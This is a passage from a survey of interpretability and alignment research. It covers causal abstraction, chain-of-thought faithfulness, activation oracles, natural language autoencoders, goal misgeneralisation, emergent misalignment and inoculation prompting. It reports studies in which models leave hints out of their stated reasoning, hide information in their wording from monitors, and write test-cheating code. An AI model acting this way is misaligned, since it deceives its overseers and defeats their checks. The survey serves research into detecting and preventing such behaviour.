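The two studies don't really conflict, because Huang and colleagues predicted which answers a single model would get right, while Li and colleagues predicted which rule a model would follow by comparing it to others with known rules. An attention pattern can be a good sign of a model's rule across many models because training tends to produce the two together. This kind of evidence is harder to get for large commercial models, since nobody has hundreds of versions of one to compare.

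Prediction is also harder on more demanding tasks. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which entrants must predict whether a model that has solved a mathematical olympiad problem would still succeed on altered versions, for example with different numbers. For an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model, a simple probe was right 58% of the time and a classifier based on the model's confidence was right 69% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The margins of error were about 8 and 10 points respectively, so the probe may have been no better than guessing.

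### When almost any algorithm fits

A high IIA also doesn't prove that the aligned algorithm is the only one that fits the network, or that its variables are where the researchers placed them. Sutter and colleagues report that *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Maniu and colleagues, 2025) showed that many algorithms can align with the same network. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that even a single algorithm's variables can align with the network in more than one way.

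An *alignment map* translates a network's activations into the variables of an algorithm and back. Researchers usually use linear maps, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require them to. Sutter and colleagues proved that if the map can be arbitrarily complex, then under fairly mild assumptions *any* algorithm that gives the right answers fits *any* network that does the task. The algorithm would pass every test that swaps values produced by real inputs.

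Roughly, this is possible because the map can perform the computation itself. If every input produces a distinct activation, the map can recover the input from the activation and compute what the algorithm would answer after the swap. If some activation makes the later layers produce that answer, the map can supply it. The swaps would then succeed even if the network had nothing resembling the algorithm's variables.

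The researchers also trained such maps on the task of choosing the right name in a sentence. Their algorithm had one inner variable, the order in which the names appeared. With a complex map, the algorithm perfectly fitted language models with random weights, which can't do the task. A model with 410 million parameters began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the most complex map gave a nearly perfect IIA at every stage, including before training. The linear map's IIA rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy.

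In a smaller network, the choice of map also affected where the variables seemed to be. The linear map located them much less well in the third layer than in earlier ones, but the complex map located them about equally well in every layer. One proposed algorithm stayed near 50% under every map, which the researchers attribute to their maps not being powerful enough. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but it does not guarantee that training can find it.

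If the map between the network's internals and the algorithm is complex enough, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is likely to be high whether or not the network uses the algorithm. A high IIA is then no better evidence of how the network works than a correct answer such as "Tokyo".

### Restricting the maps

The usual reply is to allow only linear maps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) supports this restriction by arguing that if a simple linear step can extract some information, later parts of the network can probably extract it too. The paper adds that, when it was written, no pretrained large language model was known to store a causal variable non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues, however, cite several studies as strong evidence that some concepts are represented non-linearly. If they are right, a linear map could miss a variable that the model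 uses.

Linear maps can also find variables that aren't there. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that some of these maps link causally unrelated features in a way that imitates the proposed variable. In one test, such a map made it seem that the gender of a sentence's subject controlled whether the verb was singular or plural. Maps that only rotate the activation are more restricted, but they failed to find meaningful variables in tasks that needed more flexibility. Perhaps no kind of map can find every real variable without also finding false ones.

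A better safeguard is to require that the map also work on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues tested a map on names that weren't in its training data, the IIA was low. Their maps did work on new sentences with names from the training data, so the new inputs have to differ in ways that matter. For the city algorithm, researchers could learn the alignment from one set of countries and test it on others, with different wording. Huang and colleagues did something similar when they changed the currency format or the language of the names.

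Researchers can also repeat the procedure on a network that can't do the task. If the IIA is just as high there, the score reflects what the map learned, not what the network was doing. This check would have revealed the perfect scores on random networks, but a difference in scores doesn't prove that an alignment is right.

### What a successful swap leaves open

Swapping the task variable from the Tokyo prompt into a question about Australia can show whether the model inferred "capital" or "largest city". It also tests whether that variable controls the answer. This is better than asking about Australia in a new prompt because the variable's value comes from the run that produced "Tokyo".

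But the swap distinguishes only between the tasks the researchers put into the algorithm. If the model had inferred "seat of government", inserting that value would also produce "Canberra". To tell the two tasks apart, researchers would need a country like the Netherlands, whose capital is Amsterdam but whose government sits in The Hague.

A swap also tests only the steps the algorithm specifies. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish an explanation that produces the same outputs as a model from one that also matches the model's internal steps. The city algorithm might match the model in keeping the task and the country separate, but it treats the lookup as a single step, so the swaps would succeed however the model finds the city.

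The model's objective is harder to test with swaps. Whether its behaviour is directed at accuracy or at approval, the model needs to represent the task and the country, so it could pass every swap in the table. To look for a difference, researchers would have to add a variable for what the user wants to hear and find prompts where that variable should change the answer, such as one from the user who insists on Sydney.

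## Asking for a description of the task

The simplest way to find out which task a model is performing is to ask it, but its answer may be based only on the prompt, not on any knowledge of its own activations. After "England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:", a model might explain that it was naming capitals, which anyone could work out by reading the prompt. Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of carrying the 1 in addition seems to be this kind of explanation.

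Reasoning that a model writes *before* its answer, known as a chain of thought, may be better evidence because it becomes part of the model's input and can therefore affect the answer. Developers now train many models to write long chains of thought, but these are not necessarily accurate records of what the model did.

### What makes written reasoning faithful

A chain of thought is faithful if it correctly describes how the model reached its answer. Barez and colleagues divide faithfulness into four conditions. In their example, a model has to find the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. It writes that the third side is 13 cm, adds up the sides and answers 30 cm.

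- *Causal relevance* means that the steps make a difference. If someone changed a step to its opposite and the model still answered 30, that step would be irrelevant.
- *Causal dependence* means that the answer comes from the steps and not from something else. A model fails this condition if the prompt contains the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm" and the model copies the 32 without mentioning where it came from.
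- *Completeness* means that the text includes every critical cause of the answer, though not every internal computation.
- *Soundness* means that the steps follow proper standards of reasoning, such as logic.

Soundness is an odd requirement because a model can reason badly, and an accurate record of bad reasoning is unsound. Barez and colleagues concede that this requirement isn't strict, but they describe the four conditions as jointly necessary. The other three are enough for judging whether the text reveals which task the model performed.

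Sometimes a problem is visible in the text alone. In another example from the paper, a model calculates the third side as 16, then adds 13 to the other two sides and gets the right perimeter. The 13 must have come from some computation that the text leaves out.

### Counting how often the reasoning mentions a hint

Most problems aren't visible in the text, so researchers create a known cause and check whether the text mentions it. They ask a question with and without a hint, keep the cases where the hint changed the answer, and calculate:

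acknowledgement rate = changed answers where the reasoning acknowledges the hint / all changed answers

In an early experiment of this kind, Turpin and colleagues reordered multiple-choice options so that the right one was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose that position on later questions where it was wrong, and their explanations never mentioned the pattern. Chen and colleagues later put hints in the questions. When a hint changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so about 39% of the time.

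Acknowledgement rates vary much more between reasoning models than those two figures do, though people often cite the figures as if they described reasoning models in general. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight models. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint and with each of six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hint changed the answer in 10,276 of them. The acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did. The rate also varied with the kind of hint. It was 53.9% for hints that appealed to sycophancy and 35.5% for those that appealed to consistency.

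Small differences between models in this experiment mean little, because the rate depends on the method used to classify responses as acknowledgements. When Young classified the same 10,276 cases with three methods, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. On sycophancy hints, two of the methods agreed barely more often than by chance. The gap between 39.7% and 89.9% is too large to be explained by the choice of method.

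A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only about 28.6% of their final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and systematically suppress it in their answers to the user. Another possible explanation is that final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, someone who reads only the final answer will usually not learn about the hint.

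Young cites an experiment in which Cornish and Rogers gave 445 logic puzzles with hints to DeepSeek-R1. The model acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints but fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. If that pattern holds more widely, a model is least likely to acknowledge a hint when the hint led it to the right answer.

The rate can also make reasoning look less faithful than it is, as Zaman and Srivastava warn in a paper that Barez and colleagues cite. Suppose a model is nearly undecided between two options and a hint leads it to choose one. Its reasoning is incomplete if it doesn't mention the hint, but the steps it wrote may still have contributed most to its answer.

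### Tasks that need written reasoning

A model can copy a hinted answer without writing anything, so it can leave the hint out of its reasoning and still give that answer. Other tasks are too hard for a model to do without writing out intermediate results. Liu, Zhao and colleagues found that models rarely had the right answer to competition mathematics problems early in their reasoning. When a model solves a problem like that, it must do some of the computation in the text it writes.

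This is the main reason to keep reading chains of thought even though they are sometimes unfaithful. According to Young, Baker and colleagues argue that the text can be useful for monitoring without perfectly mirroring the computation, as long as it correlates with the behaviour the monitor is looking for. Barez and colleagues, who are among the strongest critics of treating chains of thought as explanations, also recommend continuing to use them for monitoring. They object to relying on the text without checking it, and estimate that 21.7% of 1,000 recent papers on the subject did so.

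A model can need the text of its reasoning without using it the way a reader would expect. Roger and Greenblatt showed that models can encode information that a reader wouldn't notice in the wording of their reasoning. A model may also write steps that it doesn't use. Qwen3-32B, for example, kept a wrong record of a sum and then gave the right total.

Researchers can test for both problems by editing the text. Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short, paraphrased them and inserted mistakes into them to see whether the answer changed. If a mistake in one step changes the answer accordingly and a paraphrase doesn't, the model is probably using the ordinary meaning of that step. In their tests, models depended on their written reasoning much more for some tasks than for others. The Tokyo prompt is at the low end of that range, because a capable model can answer it at once, so any reasoning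 it wrote could be irrelevant to the answer.

### Activation oracles

Another option is to train a second model to describe what is in the first one's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained models to answer questions about activations in ordinary English. The oracle is a copy of the model under study with some extra training. Its prompt gives the layer that the activations came from, some placeholder characters, and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" At each placeholder, the researchers add one of the activations to the oracle's own:

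h(new) = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

Here h is the oracle's activation at the placeholder, v is the activation from the model under study, and ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. The formula rescales v to the length of h, so that activations from different places have a similar strength.

The oracle was trained on about a million examples of three kinds. It answered questions about instructions that a model was following, answered yes/no questions about a text (for example, whether a statement was true), and predicted up to 20 of the words before or after the activations. The last kind is easy to produce in bulk because any text can be used and nobody has to label it.

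Anyone can ask an oracle a new question without training a new probe, but the question can influence the answer. Anthropic's researchers trained some oracles and found that simple rewordings could shift the oracles' scores by about 10%. One oracle, asked about a response about electronic locks, gave a made-up explanation about how memorable a brand name was.

### Natural language autoencoders

Training an oracle also requires questions with known answers, and nobody has an answer key for most of what a model represents. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this by checking whether a description contains enough information to rebuild the activation. Their method, which they published in May 2026, works as follows:

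1. Run the model under study on some text and record its activation h at one token in one layer.
2. Give h to a *verbaliser*, a copy of the model that receives h in place of a word and writes a description of a few short paragraphs.
3. Give only the description to a *reconstructor*, a copy of the model's layers up to the one that h came from. It produces an estimate of the activation, ĥ.
4. Adjust the reconstructor to bring ĥ closer to h. At the same time, use reinforcement learning to reward the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to a smaller error.

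The error is the squared distance between h and ĥ, and the researchers report it as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that ignored the description and always produced h̄ would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If always producing h̄ gave an error of 0.5 and using the descriptions reduced the error to 0.15, the FVE would be 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7.

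Two untrained copies of a model can't do this, because the verbaliser has never received an activation in place of a word and writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both copies on text summaries. To get these, they asked Claude Opus 4.5 to read a passage and list what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of it. This training gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and the reinforcement learning raised it to 0.6 to 0.8. A penalty for drifting too far from the original style helped keep the descriptions readable.

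A description can produce a low error without being readable or true, as the researchers acknowledge. The verbaliser and reconstructor could in principle have developed a private code. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the plain English meaning of the descriptions.

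But the descriptions contain many false claims. One false claim was that a passage about Korean historical records mentioned a particular chronicle. Claims about the general theme of a passage were true more often than claims about details, and claims that also appeared in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training even as reconstruction, measured by FVE, improved.

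### Identifying an activation without explaining it

Reconstruction can reward a description that gets the task wrong. Suppose the model is naming capitals, but a verbaliser describes the activation at the end of the Tokyo prompt as "a list of countries and their largest cities, with Tokyo expected next". The reconstructor could still use "countries", "cities" and "Tokyo" to produce something very close to the right activation. Changing "largest cities" to "capitals" might hardly affect the reconstruction error.

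Šekrst and Geld (2026) make this objection in general terms in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. A successful reconstruction shows that a description contains enough information to recover the activation, but the description may still be wrong about what the activation does. They see the same problem with chains of thought, where people take the text accompanying a process to be a report on it.

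A related method had already shown signs of the problem. In *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*, Chalnev independently developed a similar pair of models. When the models rebuilt an activation from its description, the original was the closest match among 1,000 activations 95.7% of the time. Chalnev warned that this mostly confirmed that the models could turn an activation into text and back, not that the descriptions were good. He thought they were usually guesses about the surrounding text.

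In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) separated the two abilities in an experiment on one of the autoencoders that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released. He used the reconstructor to rebuild an activation from each competing description, then selected the description whose rebuilt activation was closest in direction to the original.

| Competing description | How often the verbaliser's own description won |
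|---|---|
| The description of an activation from another conversation | 100% (320 of 320 comparisons) |
| The same description with one claim changed | 60.2% (chance is 50%) |

The altered descriptions kept at least 96% of the original wording but changed a fact, for example by replacing "trademark" with "copyright". The second result comes from only 35 cases and has a standard error of 6.7 points, so it could easily be chance. By comparison, paraphrasing a description without changing its meaning moved the rebuilt activation only 2.1% as far as switching to another conversation's description did.

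The experiment assumes that the verbaliser's original description was true. This is a serious weakness because these descriptions contain many false claims. If the passage was about neither trademarks nor copyright, both versions would be false and the judge would have no right answer to find. Such cases would pull the score toward 50% even if the reconstructor could tell true claims from false ones. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did find some evidence that it can, since deleting true claims from a description hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, though the effect was noisy. A good reconstruction therefore provides little support for any single claim in a description, such as the claim that the task is to name a capital rather than a largest city.

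### Editing a description

A better test of a claim is to change it and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The description of the model's activation at the line break mentioned a rabbit, and the model ended the second line with "rabbit". The researchers then changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the description and changed related words to match, such as "carrots" to "cheese". They rebuilt one activation from the original description and another from the edited one, scaled up the difference between the two, and added it to the model's own activation. About half the time, the model then ended the line as intended, mostly with "mouse" or "house".

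That result might only show that the edit made the word "mouse" more likely, so another of their experiments is more informative. A prompt asked for an odd number, but a formula in the instructions rewarded even ones, and the model nearly always chose an even number. Editing the description to say that even numbers were *penalised* made the model choose odd numbers more often, although the edit didn't name any number. But small changes to the prompt altered the model's choice, and the experiment didn't seem to replicate with the public version of the model.

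The researchers take this as evidence that the description captured one of the model's beliefs. Šekrst and Geld point out that the added vector may act like a new instruction that even numbers are penalised. The model's response would then show that it can use such information, but not that the original description accurately described what it had been using.

### How the describer knows

Suppose a verbaliser reads the activation at the end of the Tokyo prompt and correctly reports that the model is naming capitals. The activation may encode "capital". But the verbaliser could also have recovered the words "England", "London" and "Japan" from the activation and guessed the task from them, as any reader could. An oracle could also have picked up the answer from its question, since "Is the model naming capitals?" suggests one. The correct description fits all of these possibilities, just as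 "Tokyo" fits both "capital" and "largest city", so it doesn't show which task the describer was performing.

This has already caused trouble in practice. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* attributes many of the apparent successes of one set of public oracles to "text inversion", in which an oracle infers the nearby text and paraphrases it. Those oracles were trained largely to predict nearby words, so it isn't surprising that they learned to do this. They also gave answers too vague to be wrong, and made things up when asked for more detail. *Building Better Activation Oracles* introduces training data designed to discourage text inversion, and reports modest reductions in vagueness and made-up content.

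Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that a verbaliser could infer more than the activation encodes. They speculate that this is less likely when the verbaliser receives a single activation instead of the whole text. That seems reasonable for long passages, but one activation may be enough to recover a short prompt like the Tokyo one.

Each possible source of a correct description calls for its own control:

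| Where the description might come from | Control |
|---|---|
| The input text | Give the describer the text without the activations, or ask about something the text doesn't contain |
| The wording of the question | Keep the question and swap in an activation from a different run |
| What the describer already knows | Ask about something that its own training can't have taught it |

The simplest control is to withhold the activations. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) gave describers only the original text and the question. On some of the tasks researchers had been using to evaluate these methods, the activations added nothing, so a high score on those tasks can't show that the describer learned anything from inside the model. The same applies to the main accuracy tests of natural language autoencoders, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expect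 a model with the full text to do well on all of them.

Swapping the activation tests whether the describer responds to it at all. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) uses this control on a method that ranks a list of candidate concepts. The list stays the same while the activation changes, so a describer that relied only on the list or the question would give the same ranking both times. A describer that reconstructed the text from each activation would still pass, so this control doesn't replace the others.

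It also helps to know exactly what an activation can contain. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) generates short stories and marketplace scenes by filling in the blanks of a fixed template. An activation from partway through a text can't encode how later blanks were filled, so any claim about them is a guess, even if it is correct.

### Secrets that aren't in the text

The strongest of these controls is to ask about a secret that appears in neither the text nor the describer's training. Karvonen and colleagues used 20 models that other researchers had fine-tuned to play Taboo. Each gave hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without ever saying it. The word wasn't in the prompts. The oracle couldn't have learned it in training either, because it had trained only on activations from the original model, before the fine-tuning.

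The oracle named the right word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading a model's internals. In a second test, the models followed an extra instruction hidden in the prompt in coded form, and the oracle identified it 59% of the time, compared with 52%. Text inversion is harder to rule out in that test because the prompt contained the instruction. A 21% success rate is too low to rely on, but it is better evidence that the oracle reads activations than a much higher score on questions that the text could answer.

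Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, used the same kind of models and removed even more of the text's influence. They ran the original model and its fine-tuned version on the same prompt and gave the verbaliser only the difference between their activations:

difference = h(fine-tuned) − h(original)

The text is identical in both runs, so the remaining difference should mostly reflect the fine-tuning. The verbaliser named the secret word for most of the models. The most informative activations came from before the user's message, where a transformer has no information about what the user will ask.

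They also checked that the verbaliser could interpret vectors that no text had produced. They combined the activations of three words, as in "king" − "man" + "woman", and looked for the fourth word ("queen") in the description. At the best position, the descriptions contained the fourth word 80–87% of the time and almost never mentioned the subtracted word. Association with one of the added words can't fully explain this, because the combination still led to the fourth word 77–82% of the time in cases where "woman" or its equivalent never did so by itself.

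*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests for a different kind of secret, something a model may know but won't state. The model reads English essays by native speakers of nine different languages, and the verbaliser's description should reveal the writer's native language. This is a good test of whether a description goes beyond what the model would say, but a weaker test of where the description comes from, because the clues are in the essay and a verbaliser that recovered some of the phrasing could work out the language on its own.

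### Blind spots

A describer can also miss something that is in the activations. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, expected an oracle trained on a Taboo model's activations to be especially good at finding that model's secret, but they found the opposite. The table gives the results for models that were willing to give hints and were fine-tuned only on Taboo games.

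| The oracle trained on activations from | Named the exact secret word | Named the word or something close in meaning |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 94% | 99% |
| A model with a different secret | 71% | 86% |
| A model with the same secret | 35% | 51% |

A linear probe could still find the secret in the third oracle's activations, so the information had reached the oracle but not its answer. The oracle may have learned to ignore the secret because it was present throughout training but never useful for answering the training questions. The differences were smaller for models that had learned to refuse questions about their secret, and all the experiments used one 8-billion-parameter model and five secret words. Even so, an oracle's failure to mention a task is weak evidence that the model isn't doing it, especially if the oracle trained on the same model.

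Researchers could combine these controls by fine-tuning a model to name the largest city whenever someone asks for a capital, then asking it for the capital of Japan. It would answer "Tokyo", and the text alone would suggest that its task was to name the capital. If a verbaliser trained only on the original model reported "largest city", neither the text nor the verbaliser's training could easily explain the report. If it reported "capital", it might have correctly read the user's request from the activation but missed the task the model was performing.

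## Why training on correct answers leaves the objective open

Developers can't write an objective into a model's weights, so they reward outputs and hope that the model's behaviour becomes directed at what they intended. But reward depends on the model's outputs, so it can't distinguish between two objectives that lead to equally good outputs on the training data.

Call the objectives A and B, and let π_A and π_B be the behaviour of a model that pursues each one. Training leaves the choice between them open when

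E[reward of π_A on training inputs] = E[reward of π_B on training inputs], but π_A(x) ≠ π_B(x) for some x outside training

where E is the average. Suppose A is accuracy, B is the user's approval, and a program marks answers about capitals against an atlas. If every user in training is happy with the correct answer, a model that knows 98% of the capitals earns an average reward of 0.98 under either objective. The two come apart only when someone insists that Australia's capital is Sydney.

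If 1% of the training questions came from users like that, B would earn about 0.97, and the difference in reward would favour A. If the marker were a person who shared the users' mistake, A would earn 0.97 and training would favour B. So training can produce the wrong objective either because the reward is wrong, or because the reward is right but no training question makes the two objectives give different answers.

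When different behaviours earn equal rewards, which one the model learns depends on which is easier for that kind of model to learn, and the reward gives no information about that.

### A planted shortcut

*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, September 2026) describes training sets in which a wrong rule always gave the right answer. Small transformers with about 10 million parameters had to evaluate expressions such as add(square(double(2)), 1), keeping only the last digit at each step. Doubling 2 gives 4, squaring that gives 16, which becomes 6, and adding 1 gives 7. The models learned to write out all the working and then the answer.

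In one training set, every problem took the result z of a long inner calculation, raised it to the fourth power, and added a number chosen to make the final answer equal z. For example, if z is 3, its fourth power is 81, which the problem reduces to 1, and adding 2 gives 3. A model could therefore answer correctly either by doing the final sum or by copying z from earlier in its working. In testing, the researchers changed the added number. If it is 5 instead of 2, the correct answer is 6, but copying z still gives 3.

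They made six such training sets and tested each model on 300 new problems like those in training and 300 in which the shortcut was decoupled from the answer. The shortcut rate is the share of decoupled problems on which the model gave the shortcut's answer.

| Planted shortcut | Accuracy, shortcut intact | Accuracy, shortcut decoupled | Shortcut rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy a result from deep in the working | 100.0% | 7.0% | 92.7% |
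| Use a number hidden in an intermediate step | 99.7% | 0.3% | 99.3% |
| Add up the first three intermediate results | 100.0% | 10.3% | 88.0% |
| Add up the last three intermediate results | 100.0% | 1.0% | 79.7% |
| Add up the positions of zeros in the working | 100.0% | 14.7% | 69.7% |
| Check if the answer falls at an odd or even position | 100.0% | 9.7% | 90.3% |

The shortcut rates make this convincing, because a model that was just bad at the task wouldn't keep giving the one wrong answer the shortcut predicts. The last row has only two possible answers, so a model that guessed would have been right about half the time. The evidence is weaker for the zeros, where at least 15% of the answers matched neither rule.

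Training on correct working, with every intermediate step written out, didn't prevent any of this, but hiding the shortcut helped. A second set of models had the same basic design but solved each subproblem in a separate context, without seeing the rest of the working. They got between 86% and 99.7% of the decoupled problems right.

The paper's explanation is a preference for simplicity. A shortcut fits all the training data and is shorter to describe than the intended rule, so a learner that picks the shortest rule that fits will pick the shortcut. In one example, the intended rule accepts any block of 0s followed by an equally long block of 1s. If the training strings have at most four digits, "accept only 01 and 0011" fits them all and may be shorter to state. It was reasonable to dismiss quus because plus is simpler, but here the simplest rule that fits is the wrong one. The proof is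 about an idealised learner, though, and the experiments don't measure how simple each rule is for a transformer.

A network this small can hardly be said to have an objective. It learned the wrong function, but the same argument applies when the competing rules are about which goal to pursue.

### The agent that ran past the coin

Researchers had already seen this in game-playing agents. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent trained on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts on the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The only reward was 10 points for getting the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, so getting the coin and getting to the end earned the same reward. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent generally ignored it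 and ran skilfully to the end.

They call this *goal misgeneralisation*. It differs from ordinary failure because the agent keeps its skills, and their formal definition reflects that. The agent must earn a low reward in the new setting, and its actions must be more probable if it is pursuing some reward than if it is an undirected device. An observer can then use Bayes' rule to infer which reward best explains those actions.

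Even that leaves more than one possible objective. The agent might have been heading for the wall behind the coin instead of moving right, and the researchers needed further experiments to favour "move right".

Success rates are also hard to interpret. In a later version of the test, *CoinRun* (2023) reports that the standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The baseline makes the standard agent's rate less convincing as a partial success, because the difference could just come from that agent being better at avoiding lava and monsters.

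A few training examples that separate the two objectives can greatly reduce the problem. Langosco and colleagues did this by placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by Shah and colleagues, describes an agent that trained with coins placed anywhere in the last fifth of the level and then learned to find them anywhere in the level. Such examples do in training what the question about Australia does in testing, but the developer has to know which two objectives to separate.

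In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. That is the wrong goal if the developers wanted lines, but it isn't clear that the agent made a mistake, because the training reward was consistent with seeking either the colour or the shape.

### The same code with a different request

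With language models, the prompt is also part of the training data, so a model can learn different things from identical outputs depending on what the user asked for.

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to answer ordinary programming requests with insecure code, without warning the user. The models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. This effect is known as *emergent misalignment*. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that it was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

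Two control datasets help to locate the cause. The first paired the same requests with secure code. The second kept the insecure code word for word but had users explicitly ask for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class on security. Neither dataset made the models broadly misaligned. Since the second contained all of the insecure code, that code can't have been sufficient by itself to cause the misalignment.

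Betley and colleagues suggested that the teaching request explains the insecure code without implying bad intentions. Bayes' rule makes this more precise. Suppose a well-meaning assistant would slip a security hole into ordinary code 2% of the time and a malicious one 50% of the time. Each insecure answer then multiplies the odds that the assistant is malicious by 25. If the user asks for a security hole, both assistants provide one about equally often, so the answer barely changes the odds. Fine-tuning changes a model most when the model had assigned the training outputs a low probability, although it isn't literally Bayesian inference.

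To explain why the models didn't just learn to write bad code, *Follow the Gradient* (2026) cites an argument by Soligo and colleagues that general misalignment is a more stable solution than narrow misalignment and fits the training data better. If they are right, general misalignment is easier to learn, like the shortcuts above, although here the easier rule is the broader one.

The teaching request was less protective than it first appeared. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the same three datasets. The model trained on the teaching examples gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the researchers surrounded those questions with text about preparing materials for a class. The model trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same added text. GPT-4o hardly showed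 the effect, at 0.3%, so it isn't universal. At least in GPT-4.1, the request seems to have changed when the bad behaviour appears as well as how much of it there is.

### Asking for the bad behaviour in training

If a request in the prompt can explain away a bad output, developers can add such a request on purpose. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) and Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) proposed this at the same time, in papers both titled *Inoculation Prompting*. The developer adds a request for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts, trains on the same outputs as before, and removes the request when people use the model.

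In their simplest test, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on maths questions with answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. The model normally learned both habits. When every training prompt began with "You always speak in Spanish", it learned to answer in English, often in capitals. When the training answers were the same but the instruction was about capitals, it learned to answer in Spanish with normal capitalisation.

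The researchers then trained models on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". This removed nearly all the broad misalignment, and the models still learned to write insecure code. A more specific instruction, which mentioned that the code often had subtle errors, also worked. A placebo with very similar wording but no mention of errors did not, so the effect depends on the instruction's meaning and not just on a difference between the training and test prompts. The researchers think the instruction makes the outputs less surprising, which reduces the pressure on the model to change in general.

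Wichers and colleagues applied the method to a case closer to everyday development. They trained Qwen-2-7B on programming solutions that were all cheats, written to return the expected value for the one test in the prompt. When the training prompts asked for this kind of code, the model cheated less and solved more problems than one trained on the same solutions without that request. With two of the four prompts, the model also solved more problems than it had before training, presumably because the cheats still taught it how to format code and follow instructions.

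The method also reduced flattery, toxicity and reliance on a misleading cue in restaurant reviews. Instructions that drew out more of the bad behaviour before training tended to work better, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90 in four of the five cases tested. But the method can be fragile. On the flattery task, an instruction to behave as if the user's solution was correct became much less effective when the researchers changed "behave" to "respond".

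Later tests found that much of the bad behaviour remained. Tan and colleagues had themselves noticed that the prompt "You write secure code" could bring back broad misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues brought it back with harmless prompts, such as one that told the model to be truth-seeking. These prompts did not cause misalignment in the original GPT-4.1 or in a model trained on secure code.

*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues, 2026) measures this with five datasets of harmful advice. The inoculated 7-billion-parameter models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with no system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the training instruction restored. Part of that increase comes from the models following the instruction, which tells them to be evil. Among other prompts, the best predictor of misaligned answers was how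 closely a prompt's activations resembled those from inoculated training, with a rank correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.67 for similarity in the meaning of the text. A prompt such as "You write secure code" may therefore be closer to the training context in the model's activations than its wording suggests. This result is a correlation, and the researchers don't claim that the similarity causes the behaviour.

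These experiments mostly trained models to imitate fixed outputs, often written by another model. Training a model on its own answers is closer to reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own attempts. When GPT-4.1 trained on false trivia answers it had written itself, repeating the training instruction produced 11.6% misaligned answers, compared with 21.6% when another model had written them, and milder prompts produced none. Dubiński and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that inoculation substantially reduced emergent misalignment in its own reinforcement learning. In another reinforcement-learning test, *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) found that adding a set of instructions to the test questions raised misalignment sharply in untreated models but hardly at all in inoculated ones, though the results varied a lot between training runs.

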